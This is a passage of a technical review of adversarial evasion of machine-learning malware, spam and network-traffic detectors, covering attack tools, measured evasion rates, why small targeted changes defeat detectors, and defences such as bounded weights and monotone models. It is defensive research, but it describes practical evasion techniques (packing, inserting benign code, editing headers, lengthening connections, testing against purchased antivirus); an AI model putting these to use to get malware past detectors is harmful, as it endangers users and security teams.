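*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* presents the largest collection of evasive malware so far. It has 77,943 changed files, with 44,347 sorted by malware family and 33,596 by type, such as spyware. The researchers ran five tools in six configurations on each original program and kept the version with the lowest EMBER score, preferring files that had grown by no more than half. They report evasion rates of 98.35% for the files sorted by family and 92.20% for those sorted by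 type.

These rates count only the programs that EMBER had detected before the change. EMBER had already missed more than half of the first group, so the fall in its overall detection rate was much smaller there:

| | Sorted by family | Sorted by type |
|---|---|---|
| Original programs detected | 18,750 of 44,607 (42.1%) | 25,204 of 34,327 (73.4%) |
| Changed programs detected | 3,310 of 44,347 (7.5%) | 2,183 of 33,596 (6.5%) |

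The detection rate fell by about 35 percentage points in one group and 67 in the other. Of the 3,310 changed programs that EMBER detected in the first group, it had missed 3,001 before the change, so the tools had made those programs easier to detect.

Many of the changes were also large. If no version under the size limit evaded EMBER, the researchers accepted a larger one. In the group sorted by type, GAMMA increased file size by more than 1,000% on average. The researchers also didn't check whether the changed programs still worked. The tools are supposed to preserve a program's function, but errors in the software that rewrites the files can break it, so some of the files counted as evasive malware may no longer work.

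The detector's age also matters, because the 2018 EMBER model is much easier to evade than newer ones. The model released with EMBER2024 detected 97.6% of the unchanged programs in the first group, while the 2018 model detected 42.1%. The tools also had relatively little success against the newer model. The two models may have different false positive rates, so the comparison is rough. Still, a 98% evasion rate against the 2018 model is weak evidence of how easily a current detector can be evaded.

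### Random changes

Both experiments that compared random changes with targeted changes of the same size found that the random ones lowered detection far less. Kolosnjaji and colleagues found that appending random bytes did little to evade MalConv. In Zaro's tests, the convolutional network still detected 96.7% of flows after random changes of size 0.5, but only 18.7% after changes of the same size guided by its scores. These detectors are therefore not simply bad at handling any variation. The direction of a change matters much more than its size, for reasons covered in the next section.

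Random edits evade detection much more often when they are chosen from a list of useful ones. AMG picks its edits at random and got 36% of files past the decision trees. Gym-malware, released in 2018, learns by trial and error which edits to apply. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset* reports that the tool evaded its target between 10% and 24% of the time, only about two percentage points more often than random choice from the same list.

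In one test on VirusTotal, choosing changes at random even worked better than the trained version of gym-malware. Before the changes, 54 of the 65 products detected a typical file. The trained version reduced this to 26, and random choice reduced it to 16. The training had evidently fitted the tool to its practice target more than to antivirus products in general.

These results don't contradict the experiments with random bytes. The people who wrote the lists chose edits that they expected to confuse a detector, so even random selection from a list relied on much of their skill. The most consistently effective edit in gym-malware was packing, which changes nearly the whole file. A random selection that includes packing therefore can't show that small changes are enough to evade detection.

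### Spam filters and the value of feedback

An attacker who can see how the detector reacts needs to change much less. Lowd and Meek measured this in 2005 with "good-word attacks," adding words typical of legitimate mail to spam that two statistical filters had blocked. Without feedback from the filter, adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked messages through. An attacker who could first send test messages needed only about 30 words.

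Adding 150 words to a 200-word spam message makes it 75% longer, while adding 30 makes it 15% longer. Both filters relied entirely on words, so the numbers don't apply directly to a filter such as SpamAssassin, which also uses other features.

Zaro's results show the same pattern two decades later. When the attack relied on a substitute model, the convolutional network still detected 75.8% of the flows at ε = 0.5. When the attack could use the network's own scores, detection fell to 18.7%. This can take well over a hundred scores for a single flow, because the attack goes through 42 features twice and may try both increasing and decreasing each one. Outsiders can't see the scores from a company's network monitor, so the 18.7% figure applies to an attacker few companies will ever face.

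### From the laboratory to deployed products

Laboratory results may overstate the danger, partly because attackers lack feedback in practice. An attacker may learn only that a connection has gone dead, not which message led to detection. Each failed attempt also gives the defender another sample to study.

Some attacks need no feedback from the detector. In the botnet experiment, fixed additions to the flows cut detection to a third, even though the attacker never saw a verdict. Other attackers can get all the feedback they want by obtaining their own copy of the product. MAB-Malware can run a commercial antivirus program in a virtual machine and test changed files on it until one evades detection. This works for software that anyone can buy, but less well for a detector that a company has trained on its own traffic.

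Another objection is that many laboratory examples could not exist in reality. In Grini and colleagues' tests, removing them cut the measured severity of most attacks by more than half. Zaro found that between 74% and 93% of changed flows, depending on the type and size of the change, were invalid because they broke a rule linking two features, such as duration and bytes per second.

Instead of removing these flows, Zaro ran the attacks again and recalculated the dependent features after every step. The results hardly changed. At ε = 0.5, the convolutional network detected 20.7% of the flows with the corrections and 18.7% without them. The two findings are compatible, because removing an invalid example also removes the valid attack that a small correction might have produced. Galli and colleagues also measured sharp drops with edited packets. Invalid examples are therefore a good reason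 to distrust a particular number, but they don't explain the whole effect.

The best evidence that laboratory tests exaggerate the fall in detection rates comes from commercial antivirus products. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset* collects the evasion rates that the makers of several tools reported. The table adds the result for random AMG from Kozák and Jureček.

| Tool | Research detectors | Commercial antivirus |
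|---|---|---|
| MAB-Malware | 74% to 97% | 32% to 48% |
| AMG, trained against EMBER | 54% | 2.3% on average |
| AMG, choosing at random | 36% | 11.7% on average |
| GAMMA | 74% | 17% and 15% on two products |
| MalwareTotal | 99% | 93% and 99% on the same two products |

Most of these tools succeed far less often outside the laboratory. Training AMG against EMBER helped it very little against other detectors. Its evasion rate was 54% against EMBER but 11% against MalConv, and it did worse than random choice against commercial products. The dataset study found the same pattern in its own files. Tools trained against EMBER evaded EMBER well, but tools trained against other detectors generally did better against commercial products. Most of the ten leading products it tested resisted the attacks well.

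MalwareTotal is the exception, getting more than nine out of ten files past two commercial products that GAMMA rarely evaded. It also has the longest list of edits, including packing, so large changes may explain much of its success. The results come from the tool's own developers and cover only two products, but they show that a commercial detector can be vulnerable even when older tools fail against it.

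Results from VirusTotal need caution because the products there may run with different settings from those customers use, for example without the cloud service that watches what a program does when it runs. A product that misses a file on VirusTotal might therefore still catch it on a customer's computer. The 70 or so products also vary greatly in quality. In the dataset study, the leading ones mostly still detected the changed files, while some of the others missed a large share.

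An average across products can hide this variation. In a test of GAMMA with 200 files, about 47 products detected a typical file before the change and about 35 afterwards. A customer usually has only one of these products, so customers of the roughly twelve that stopped detecting the file are no longer protected against it.

Low evasion rates can also be enough for an attacker who has many files to try. At 2.3%, about one file in 43 gets through. Some programs may never evade the product however often they are changed, so the attacker can't count on any particular one succeeding. But someone who sends out thousands of different files needs only a few to work, so the defender has to stop them all.

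Companies don't rely on a single detector, but weakening one can still let much more malware through. Suppose a static detector catches 95% of malware and a second system, which watches how programs behave, independently catches 80% of what the first one misses. Together they miss 1%. If changes to the files reduce the first detector's rate to 40% but leave the programs' behaviour the same, the two systems together miss 12%, twelve times as much as before, even though the second still catches 80% of what the first misses.

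## Why small changes suffice: the position of the decision boundary

Targeted changes defeat detectors that withstand random changes of the same size. The simplest detector that behaves this way is a linear one, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

*f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

Features typical of malicious samples have positive weights, and those typical of benign samples have negative weights. The constant *b* shifts the scale so that the threshold is zero, which makes *f*(*x*) the margin. SpamAssassin and the Android malware detector DREBIN both add up their scores this way.

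### Many small steps in one direction

If an attacker changes the features by δ, the score changes by *w*·δ. Suppose no feature may change by more than ε. The score falls furthest if the attacker lowers every feature that has a positive weight by ε and raises every feature that has a negative weight by ε. Each feature then takes ε|*w*ᵢ| off the score, and the total fall is

ε(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

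Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) to explain the errors of image classifiers. If the average absolute weight is *m*, the fall is ε*mn*, so it grows with the number of features *n* even though no single feature changes by more than ε.

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 features with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker can change each feature by up to ε = 0.1. Each feature can move the score by only 0.001, but changing every feature in the direction that lowers the score moves it by 1.0. If the attacker chooses each direction at random, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it. They mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. A random change has less than one chance in a thousand of lowering the score by even 0.1.

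Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier on handwritten 3s and 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% after a coordinated change of 0.25 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also trained a neural network on randomly changed images to try to protect it. The network still misclassified between 86% and 90% of the targeted images, about as many as a normally trained network, because random changes almost never point in the harmful direction.

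In a spam filter, the attacker usually changes a few features a lot instead of changing all of them a little. Suppose a message scores 2.4 above the threshold, and certain words common in business mail have a weight of −0.4 each. Adding six such words lowers the score to the threshold, where a filter like SpamAssassin still flags the message. A seventh lowers it to 0.4 below the threshold, and the filter lets the message through. The message still contains the whole fraudulent offer, but because the filter adds up the weights, the harmless words offset the incriminating ones.

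Spammers also misspell words that count against them, as Biggio and Roli describe. If a misspelling removes a word worth 1.2, the spammer needs to add only four words instead of seven. An attacker who doesn't know the weights wastes effort on words that barely affect the score, which is why Lowd and Meek needed far fewer words once they could send test messages.

### From one message to the detection rate

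The drop in detection rate depends on the margins of all the malicious samples. Suppose these margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The detector catches every sample with a margin above zero, or 97.7% of them. If an attack lowers every score by 2.5, the mean margin becomes −0.5 and the detection rate falls to 30.9%. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the next two tables.

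| Fall in every score | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% |
| 1.0 | 84.1% |
| 1.5 | 69.1% |
| 2.0 | 50.0% |
| 2.5 | 30.9% |
| 3.0 | 15.9% |

The first half-point lowers detection by about 4 percentage points, but the step from 1.5 to 2.0 lowers it by 19. A detector can therefore do well in a test with very small changes and fail once the changes are slightly larger.

Zaro's convolutional network roughly followed this pattern. It detected 99.9% of unchanged flows, 90.9% at ε = 0.2 and 18.7% at ε = 0.5. If its margins were normally distributed and its scores fell in proportion to ε, the first two rates would imply a detection rate of about 10% at ε = 0.5, which is within the range of Zaro's five runs. For the transformer, the same calculation gives about 27%, far below the 66.7% that Zaro measured. This model of the margins explains why detection can collapse suddenly,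 but it can't reliably predict by how much.

Two detectors with the same detection rate on unchanged samples can differ greatly under attack, because that rate is a poor measure of the size of their margins. A detector whose margins have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 also catches 97.7% of malicious samples. If the samples' scores fall by 2.5, it still catches 77.3%, compared with 30.9% for the first detector.

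A strict limit on false positives makes the margins smaller, because the operator has to set the threshold above the scores of nearly all benign samples. Each increase in the threshold reduces the margin of every malicious sample by the same amount. The table assumes that benign and malicious scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 4.33, each with a standard deviation of 1. These scores are on their original scale, before the shift that puts the threshold at zero.

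| False positive rate | Threshold | Mean margin | Detection before the attack | Detection after a fall of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.68 | 99.6% | 57.2% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.00 | 97.7% | 30.9% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 1.24 | 89.2% | 10.3% |

Tightening the false-positive limit from 1% to 0.1% lowers the detection rate on unchanged malware by 8.5 percentage points, but it cuts the detection rate under attack to a third of its previous value. Security detectors often need such strict limits, so their thresholds are close to the scores of many malicious samples, even when the detectors separate malicious from benign samples well.

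### Slopes and split points

A neural network has no fixed weight for each feature, but at any given input its score has a slope for each one. The list of these slopes is the gradient, *g*. For a small enough change, the new score is approximately

*f*(*x* + δ) ≈ *f*(*x*) + *g*·δ,

so the gradient does the job of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its slope. With ε = 0.25, this single step made a network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits. With ε = 0.1, it made another network misclassify 87% of small colour photographs. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they consist largely of linear or nearly linear parts, which researchers prefer because they are easier to train.

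The slopes may change along the way, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) allowed up to 1,000 steps but typically needed about a hundred.

Decision trees have no useful gradient. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) studied tree models like EMBER's, which compare single features with fixed split points and add up the trees' outputs. A change that crosses no split point has no effect, but a slightly larger one can change the output of many trees.

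Suppose a flow lasts 0.98 seconds, and in 30 of a detector's 100 trees it reaches a test that compares its duration with a split point between 1.0 and 1.2 seconds. Lengthening the flow to 0.99 seconds doesn't change the score, but lengthening it to 1.25 seconds crosses all 30 split points. If each of those trees then contributes 0.05 less, the score falls by 1.5. The same delay might not affect another flow's score, because its other features send it to different tests.

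Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an evasion is NP-complete for tree models in general, so no known method is fast in every case. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because a standard solver found the smallest evading change in acceptable time for all the common models they tried. On handwritten digits, random forests and boosted trees were consistently easier to evade than the other models, including a three-layer neural network.

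Zaro's solver gave the opposite result for network traffic, where almost no flows could evade the trees. Both studies used exact solvers, so the difference must come from the data, the features the attacker could change and the positions of the split points, rather than from a weak search.

Ordinary training chooses split points that separate the training samples well, even if many malicious samples lie just beyond them. Two methods correct this while still using trees. Kantchelian and colleagues added evasive samples in each round of training, which made their boosted trees much harder to evade without reducing their accuracy. *Treant* (2019) describes an algorithm that chooses each split to minimise the loss after an attacker has changed the samples.

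### Why attacks transfer between models

How well changes prepared on a substitute model work on the real detector depends largely on the angle θ between the two models' gradients. Suppose the attacker makes a change of length ε, the square root of the sum of the squared feature changes, in the direction that lowers the substitute's score fastest. If the real detector is roughly linear over that distance, its score falls by

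ε × (length of its gradient) × cos θ.

Suppose a direct attack would lower the real detector's scores by 2.5. If the angle between the gradients is 60 degrees, the substitute's attack lowers them by half as much, 1.25. In the first margin example, detection then falls to 77.3%, compared with 30.9% under the direct attack. Even at 80 degrees, with 1,000 features, the substitute's attack lowers the score more than five times as far as a typical random change of the same length.

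Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that gradients align because models trained for the same task learn similar weights, even from different training data. They tested two other models on digit images that fooled a deep network. When both the deep network and a simple linear model were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs close to learned examples, agreement was 54.3%. Random errors would agree about 11% of the time, since there are nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that similar weights don't explain every shared error.

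A malware detector can give only one wrong answer for a malicious file, so two detectors agreeing on that answer means little. The more important question is whether the same changes lower both detectors' scores. Demontis and colleagues tested this on several kinds of models, using Android apps and images of digits and faces, and identified three factors. One is the angle between the two models' gradients. Another is the size of the target's own gradient, because a model with steep slopes is vulnerable to attacks from any source.

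The third factor is how irregular the substitute is. A complex model can have quirks that depend on its training data, and an attack that exploits one of them may fail even against the same type of model trained on other data. Simpler models vary less, so they usually make better substitutes. Attacks also transfer better if they push the sample well past the substitute's boundary, because the real detector's boundary will be in a slightly different place. Attacks prepared on a substitute that has a gradient can also work against random forests, which have none.

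Keeping a detector secret protects it only partly. Against Zaro's convolutional network, changes prepared on a substitute model did less damage than changes guided by the network's own scores, but far more than random changes.

### Whether linearity is the cause

Linear detectors can be vulnerable because many small effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues also claimed that linear behaviour is the main reason neural networks are vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that adding up the small effects leaves out the margin. Doubling the number of similar features doubles how far a coordinated change moves the score, but it also roughly doubles the original scores.

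They checked this by enlarging images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of features by about 50. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. The length of the change needed to fool it on 99% of the images rose from 4.6 to 31, almost in proportion to the width of the image, and the changes were just as visible as before. A detector's vulnerability depends on how far the permitted changes can move the score compared with the margin, and a large number of features doesn't by itself make it vulnerable.

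Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear classifier that small changes can't fool. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is either black or white. The classifier learned to ignore the noise and weight all the pixels on the right about equally. To change its output, an attacker has to turn the black half grey and then white, and by then the image belongs to the other class.

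This counterexample shows that linearity isn't sufficient, but it is less reassuring for malware detection than for image classification. Turning the right half of an image white makes it a white image, whereas a malicious program remains malicious even if all its features come to look benign. A malware detector could therefore weight its features as sensibly as the classifier in the example and still be easy to evade, if the attacker can change those features with little effort.

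Tanay and Griffin argue that small changes suffice because the decision boundary is tilted. Real data vary a lot in some directions of feature space and hardly at all in others. A classifier can give a large weight to a direction with little variation without changing its answers on ordinary data. The boundary then tilts towards the samples, so a small step in that direction crosses it. In one of their calculations, the standard deviation of the data is a thousand times smaller in one direction than in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes the classification of only 0.2% of the samples.

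*Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) describes how researchers deliberately tilted the decision boundary of a classifier that separates 3s from 7s. The classifier did equally well on normal images at every tilt, but the greater the tilt, the smaller the change needed to fool it. A malware detector could have the same weakness if nearly all its training files had the same value in some header field. Giving that field a weight of 0 or 5 would produce similar test results, but with a weight of 5, an attacker could change the score a lot by editing the field. Tanay and Griffin find that such extreme tilts result from too little regularisation, the penalty on complicated models during training.

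Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear explanation more directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur calculated every region on the straight line between an image and the changed version that fooled the network. Under the strict linear explanation, both images should be in the same region, but the line passed through many. The gradients along the line also differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average, so the original gradient poorly predicted the score further along.

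They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer regions along these lines, so they were more linear than ordinary networks. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. It makes sense if the problem is steepness, since the output of a linear function with a gentle slope changes little when its input changes. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on attacked examples removes the tilt, which fits Tanay and Griffin's account.

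The gradient attack worked in Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiment even though its linear approximation was poor. The attack only has to find a direction in which the score ends up on the wrong side of the boundary, and it can do that without predicting the final score accurately.

Linearity therefore only partly explains why small changes defeat neural networks. It isn't necessary, since small changes also defeat the boosted trees of Kantchelian and colleagues, which are extremely nonlinear. For linear detectors such as DREBIN, though, the calculation is exact. Nearly all the evidence in this dispute comes from images, so we can infer little from it about how steep or tilted the boundaries of real malware detectors are.

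### Making evasion more expensive

If a few heavy weights make a linear detector easy to evade, limiting them should make evasion harder. Demontis, Melis and colleagues tested this on DREBIN in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017). The standard version of DREBIN is a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier whose training penalises the sum of the squared weights. They added upper and lower limits on each weight, which forces the detector to spread its weights more evenly over many features.

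Suppose two detectors each have absolute weights that add up to 10, but one has four weights of 2.5 and the other has 20 weights of 0.5. For a sample with a margin of 2.4, flipping one feature between 0 and 1 can be enough to evade the first detector, while evading the second requires flipping five. But if the attacker can change every feature by 0.1, the score falls by 1.0 in both cases, because that fall depends only on the sum of the absolute weights. Spreading the weights therefore helps only when the attacker changes a few features, not when the attacker makes small changes to all of them.

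DREBIN's features are either 0 or 1, so attackers have to make the kind of change that evenly spread weights help resist. The experiments used 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps, 10,000 features and a fixed false positive rate of 1%. An attacker with full knowledge could reduce the standard detector's detection rate to 60% by changing two features per app. The same drop took 15 changes per app against the detector with limited weights. Demontis and colleagues call this a roughly tenfold improvement, although 15 divided by 2 is 7.5. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) also describes the number of added features needed to fool the standard version as negligible.

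The largest weight in the standard detector was about 2.5, compared with 0.5 in the new one. The new detector's detection rate on unchanged malware was only slightly lower. It also gave larger weights to features typical of malware than to features typical of benign apps, so the attacker mostly had to remove features instead of adding them. Removing features is more difficult because it can easily break an app.

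The same study shows that extensive changes can have little effect when they aren't aimed at the detector. The researchers processed malware with a commercial tool that disguises an app's code. Detection stayed at 90% or more even with the tool's most invasive setting, which encrypts most of the code. This is partly because DREBIN takes many of its features from the manifest, the file in which an app lists its components and permissions, and the tool barely alters that file.

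Spreading the weights evenly makes evasion harder but can't prevent it. When Demontis and colleagues changed many features to imitate benign apps, the malicious and benign feature lists became too similar for any choice of weights to separate them well. The only remedy then is to use features that are harder for an attacker to change. The researchers tried this by training a version of the classifier on the manifest alone, since an attacker can add entries there but can't safely remove the ones the app needs. This version detected significantly less unmodified malware than the one that also examined the code.

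## Why small changes suffice: what the detector learned from its data

The geometric explanation shows how far a small change can move a detector's score, given the detector's weights. It doesn't explain why detectors put so much weight on things that attackers can easily change. A different explanation looks for the reason in the training data:

1. Training gives weight to any feature that predicts the label, whatever the connection between them.
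2. Many features that predict the label well play no part in the malicious function.
3. Attackers can change many of these features cheaply.
4. Attackers can therefore remove much of the evidence against a malicious sample while it still works, so the detection rate falls.

The first premise holds because the training loss doesn't account for how hard a feature is to change. Suppose 90% of the botnet flows in the training data last less than a second, compared with 20% of the legitimate flows. A short duration then multiplies the odds that a flow comes from a botnet by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, while a longer one multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, or one eighth.

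If 15% of flows are malicious, the odds that a flow is malicious start at 15 to 85. If the features are independent and a flow's other features multiply those odds by 12, a short flow has a 90.5% probability of being malicious. If the bot keeps the connection open for another second, the probability falls to 20.9%, even though the bot does nothing else differently. The better a feature predicts the label in the training data, the more an attacker gains by changing it.

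The other premises are claims about particular detectors, and they involve two easily confused properties of features, spuriousness and fragility. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) calls a correlation spurious if it strongly influences the verdict even though experts know the feature is useless. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) looks for such features, also known as shortcuts, in classifiers of encrypted network traffic. A feature is fragile if an attacker can change it without losing the malicious function. Fragile features needn't be spurious. For example, if bots contact their controllers only briefly, connection duration is a sound predictor until their operator changes it.

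### The header that misled MalConv

MalConv reads a program's raw bytes, so nobody chose its features. To find out what it had learned, *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* used a method called integrated gradients, which calculates how much each part of the input contributed to the score:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

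Here *x* is the network's numerical representation of the real file, and *x*′ is its representation of an empty file. As α goes from 0 to 1, the empty file gradually turns into the real one, and the integral adds up the slopes along the way. The contributions of all the parts add up to the difference between the two files' scores.

The program's code section contributed a lot, but the headers that describe the file to Windows contributed more. The researchers suspect that the network learned a spurious correlation between the labels and how the training files' headers were written.

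They then attacked the MS-DOS header. Windows needs only two values in it, so they left those alone and changed other bytes. Of 60 malicious files, 52 evaded the network. A human analyst wouldn't be fooled, because the header is easy to replace with a standard one.

This case only partly fits the explanation. The researchers point out that the bytes they changed are the same in all ordinary Windows programs, malicious or benign, so those bytes can't have predicted the label. The weakness looks more like Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, since the training files hardly varied in this part of the header. The other headers, which do vary, are better candidates for a spurious correlation.

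More recent work suggests that the problem extends beyond headers. Perasso and colleagues found that two networks that read whole files relied on the empty spaces left by the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program. This made the code itself less relevant to the verdict. The researchers describe their dataset as small, so the finding may not hold for networks trained on millions of files.

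### Benign content and longer connections

A detector also learns what benign files look like, and attackers can exploit this by adding benign content. Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto (2019) explain in *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* that objects in a PDF that run scripts or open embedded files are a first hint of an attack, but many harmless documents contain them too. A detector therefore has to weigh these objects against the rest of the file, and the PDF format makes it easy to add material.

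*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes an experiment in which Šrndić and Laskov inserted content into malicious PDFs. The detector's scores fell from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%, although the malicious content was still there.

Herzog and colleagues studied how this works in DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses DREBIN's features. Its first layer computes 200 sums, each adding one number for every feature the app has. Some of these sums count towards malware and others towards a benign verdict. Added benign features can push a malware sum down to zero, where it no longer affects the verdict. In the experiments, attacks cut the share of active malware sums from 28% to 13%. Added features can also raise the benign sums until they outweigh the remaining malicious evidence.

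Another test used an attacker who knows nothing about the detector's features and sees only its verdicts. This attacker inserts randomly chosen pieces of benign apps, one at a time, up to 100. About half of the malware that DeepDrebin had detected then evaded it, though a hundred inserted pieces of code are not a small change. Random bytes, by contrast, did little to help malware evade MalConv. The explanation from training data predicts this difference, because random bytes resemble nothing in particular, while any piece of a benign app is likely to contain features that the detector associates with benign apps.

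Network flows offer a simpler case, because the attacker doesn't need to calculate the best change. In *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic*, multiplying every duration by five caused the detector to miss around 59% of the malicious flows. That is a large change to the feature, but usually an easy one for a bot to make.

### Detection without the fragile features

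If fragile features cause the problem, a detector without them should withstand the attack. Apruzzese and colleagues tested this on their botnet detectors by removing the features their attack changed, which were all those related to duration, exchanged bytes and number of packets. They then retrained the random forest, the neural network and the nearest-neighbour model.

The attack no longer had any effect, because changing a feature can't alter the output of a detector that doesn't use it. The effect on performance with unchanged traffic was less predictable. Every measure fell "well below acceptable values" for a network intrusion detector. Apruzzese and colleagues add that removing only the less influential features would reduce performance less, but would leave some evasion attacks possible.

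The features that made evasion easy thus also made the detectors useful. The test doesn't show whether these features were spurious, because the training and test flows came from the same recordings. A quirk of the recorded network would have predicted the labels in both, so removing it would have hurt performance as much as removing a real sign of botnets.

Removing fragile features harms a detector less when other features carry similar information. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, compared EMBER's features with 40 hand-picked ones, such as the number of functions a program imports and the number of sections it has, that are hard to change automatically without the malware's source code. For each model, they ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files that it had detected, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The table shows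 the share of files for which all eight attacks failed, and the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one.

| Model | AUC, EMBER features | Withstood attacks | AUC, 40 chosen features | Withstood attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% | 94.6% | 98.5% |
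| Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 88.6% | 0% | 83.7% | 93.5% |

Every model became much harder to evade and somewhat worse at its ordinary task. Gimenez and colleagues also selected features automatically, by examining 1,033 files that attack tools had changed and keeping only the EMBER features whose values never decreased. A random forest trained on these features withstood every attack, and its AUC fell only from 96.2% to 95.2%.

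That trade-off is much better than the one in the botnet experiment, probably because EMBER has thousands of overlapping features and a flow record has few. But the attacks all came from the same software package, so the result is weak evidence about edits that the package doesn't make. A drop of one point in AUC could also accompany a larger loss at the very low false positive rates that malware detection requires.

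### Detectors whose score cannot fall

Instead of removing features, a defender can restrict how the detector uses them. Attackers usually add content, because removing parts of a program can break it. A monotone detector is one whose score never falls when something is added. If *S* is the set of features an app has and *A* is any set of additions, then

*f*(*S* ∪ *A*) ≥ *f*(*S*).

A linear detector is monotone if none of its weights is negative. Suppose an ordinary linear detector flags apps that score above 2, and a malicious app scores 4 because it has two features worth 3 and 1. Adding five benign features worth −0.5 each lowers the score to 1.5, and the app evades detection. With a monotone detector that gives the same two features the same weights, the score can't fall below 4, whatever the attacker adds. But that detector also raises a false alarm on a legitimate app that has those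 two features and ten benign ones, which the ordinary detector would score at −1.

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes this restriction for neural networks and notes that such a detector can recognise only the features associated with malware. Kouzemtchenko's *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) starts with a fully monotone network, then relaxes the restrictions to try to recover the lost accuracy.

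Herzog and colleagues measured the downside on 224,965 Android apps from Google Play. They trained on apps from 2021, updated the detectors every month, and reported results for July 2022 to December 2024. The table gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. The evasion rates are for a white-box attacker who can insert up to 100 pieces of benign code.

| Detector | F1, ordinary | Evasion rate, ordinary | F1, monotone | Evasion rate, monotone |
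|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 30.5% | 100% | 23.6% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 100% | 23.9% | 0% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 100% | 13.1% | 0% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 96.5% | 38.4% | 0% |

MalSets is their own design. It converts each text string extracted from an app, such as a permission or web address, into 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions, it keeps only the largest number across the app's strings. An added string can only raise that number or leave it unchanged, so it can't cancel out malicious evidence. The monotone version then adds up the 200 results using only non-negative weights. Both parts are necessary, since nearly all the malware still evaded detection when the weights in the last step were unrestricted.

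Monotone MalSets scored slightly higher than ordinary DeepDrebin and well above the other monotone detectors, but almost ten points below its own unrestricted version. Because F1 combines detection and precision, these results don't show how much detection would fall at a fixed false positive rate.

The loss depends partly on how much the detector can read. If a benign app contains every feature the detector can read in a malicious one, a monotone detector must score the benign app at least as high. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of the malware when the detector read only 10,000 selected features, but for 3% when it read every string. A detector with more detailed information therefore needs less evidence that an app is benign.

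A monotone model also needs features that can only increase. EMBER includes each byte value's share of the file, and adding other bytes lowers that share. When Gimenez and colleagues trained a monotone neural network on EMBER's features, only 71.5% of the files withstood the attacks, fewer than with the ordinary network.

Sometimes a combination of fragile features is harder to change than the features themselves. If an attacker replaces a call to one Windows function with a call to an equivalent one, the number of calls to the first falls by one and the number to the second rises by one, but their sum stays the same. Gimenez and colleagues built a detector that learns such sums from examples of attacks and feeds them into a monotone network. It withstood all the attacks on 96% of the attacked files, and its AUC was 93.0%, slightly higher than the ordinary network's.

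They also proved that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone function of suitable features, so monotone detectors can in principle be as good as any other robust detector. The proof doesn't help us choose those features, though, because the detector's own score can serve as the suitable feature.

Monotonicity does not guarantee protection against an attacker who removes or disguises the malicious features. Herzog and colleagues did not test such changes. They describe it as an open problem to remove these features from real malware without breaking it.

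### Gaps in the data and drift

Gaps in the training data can also cause trouble. If an attacker can make or skip each of 20 harmless edits, a single program has more than a million working variants. Even a large collection may contain only a few of them, and Apruzzese and colleagues consider it infeasible to collect every realistic variation of an attack.

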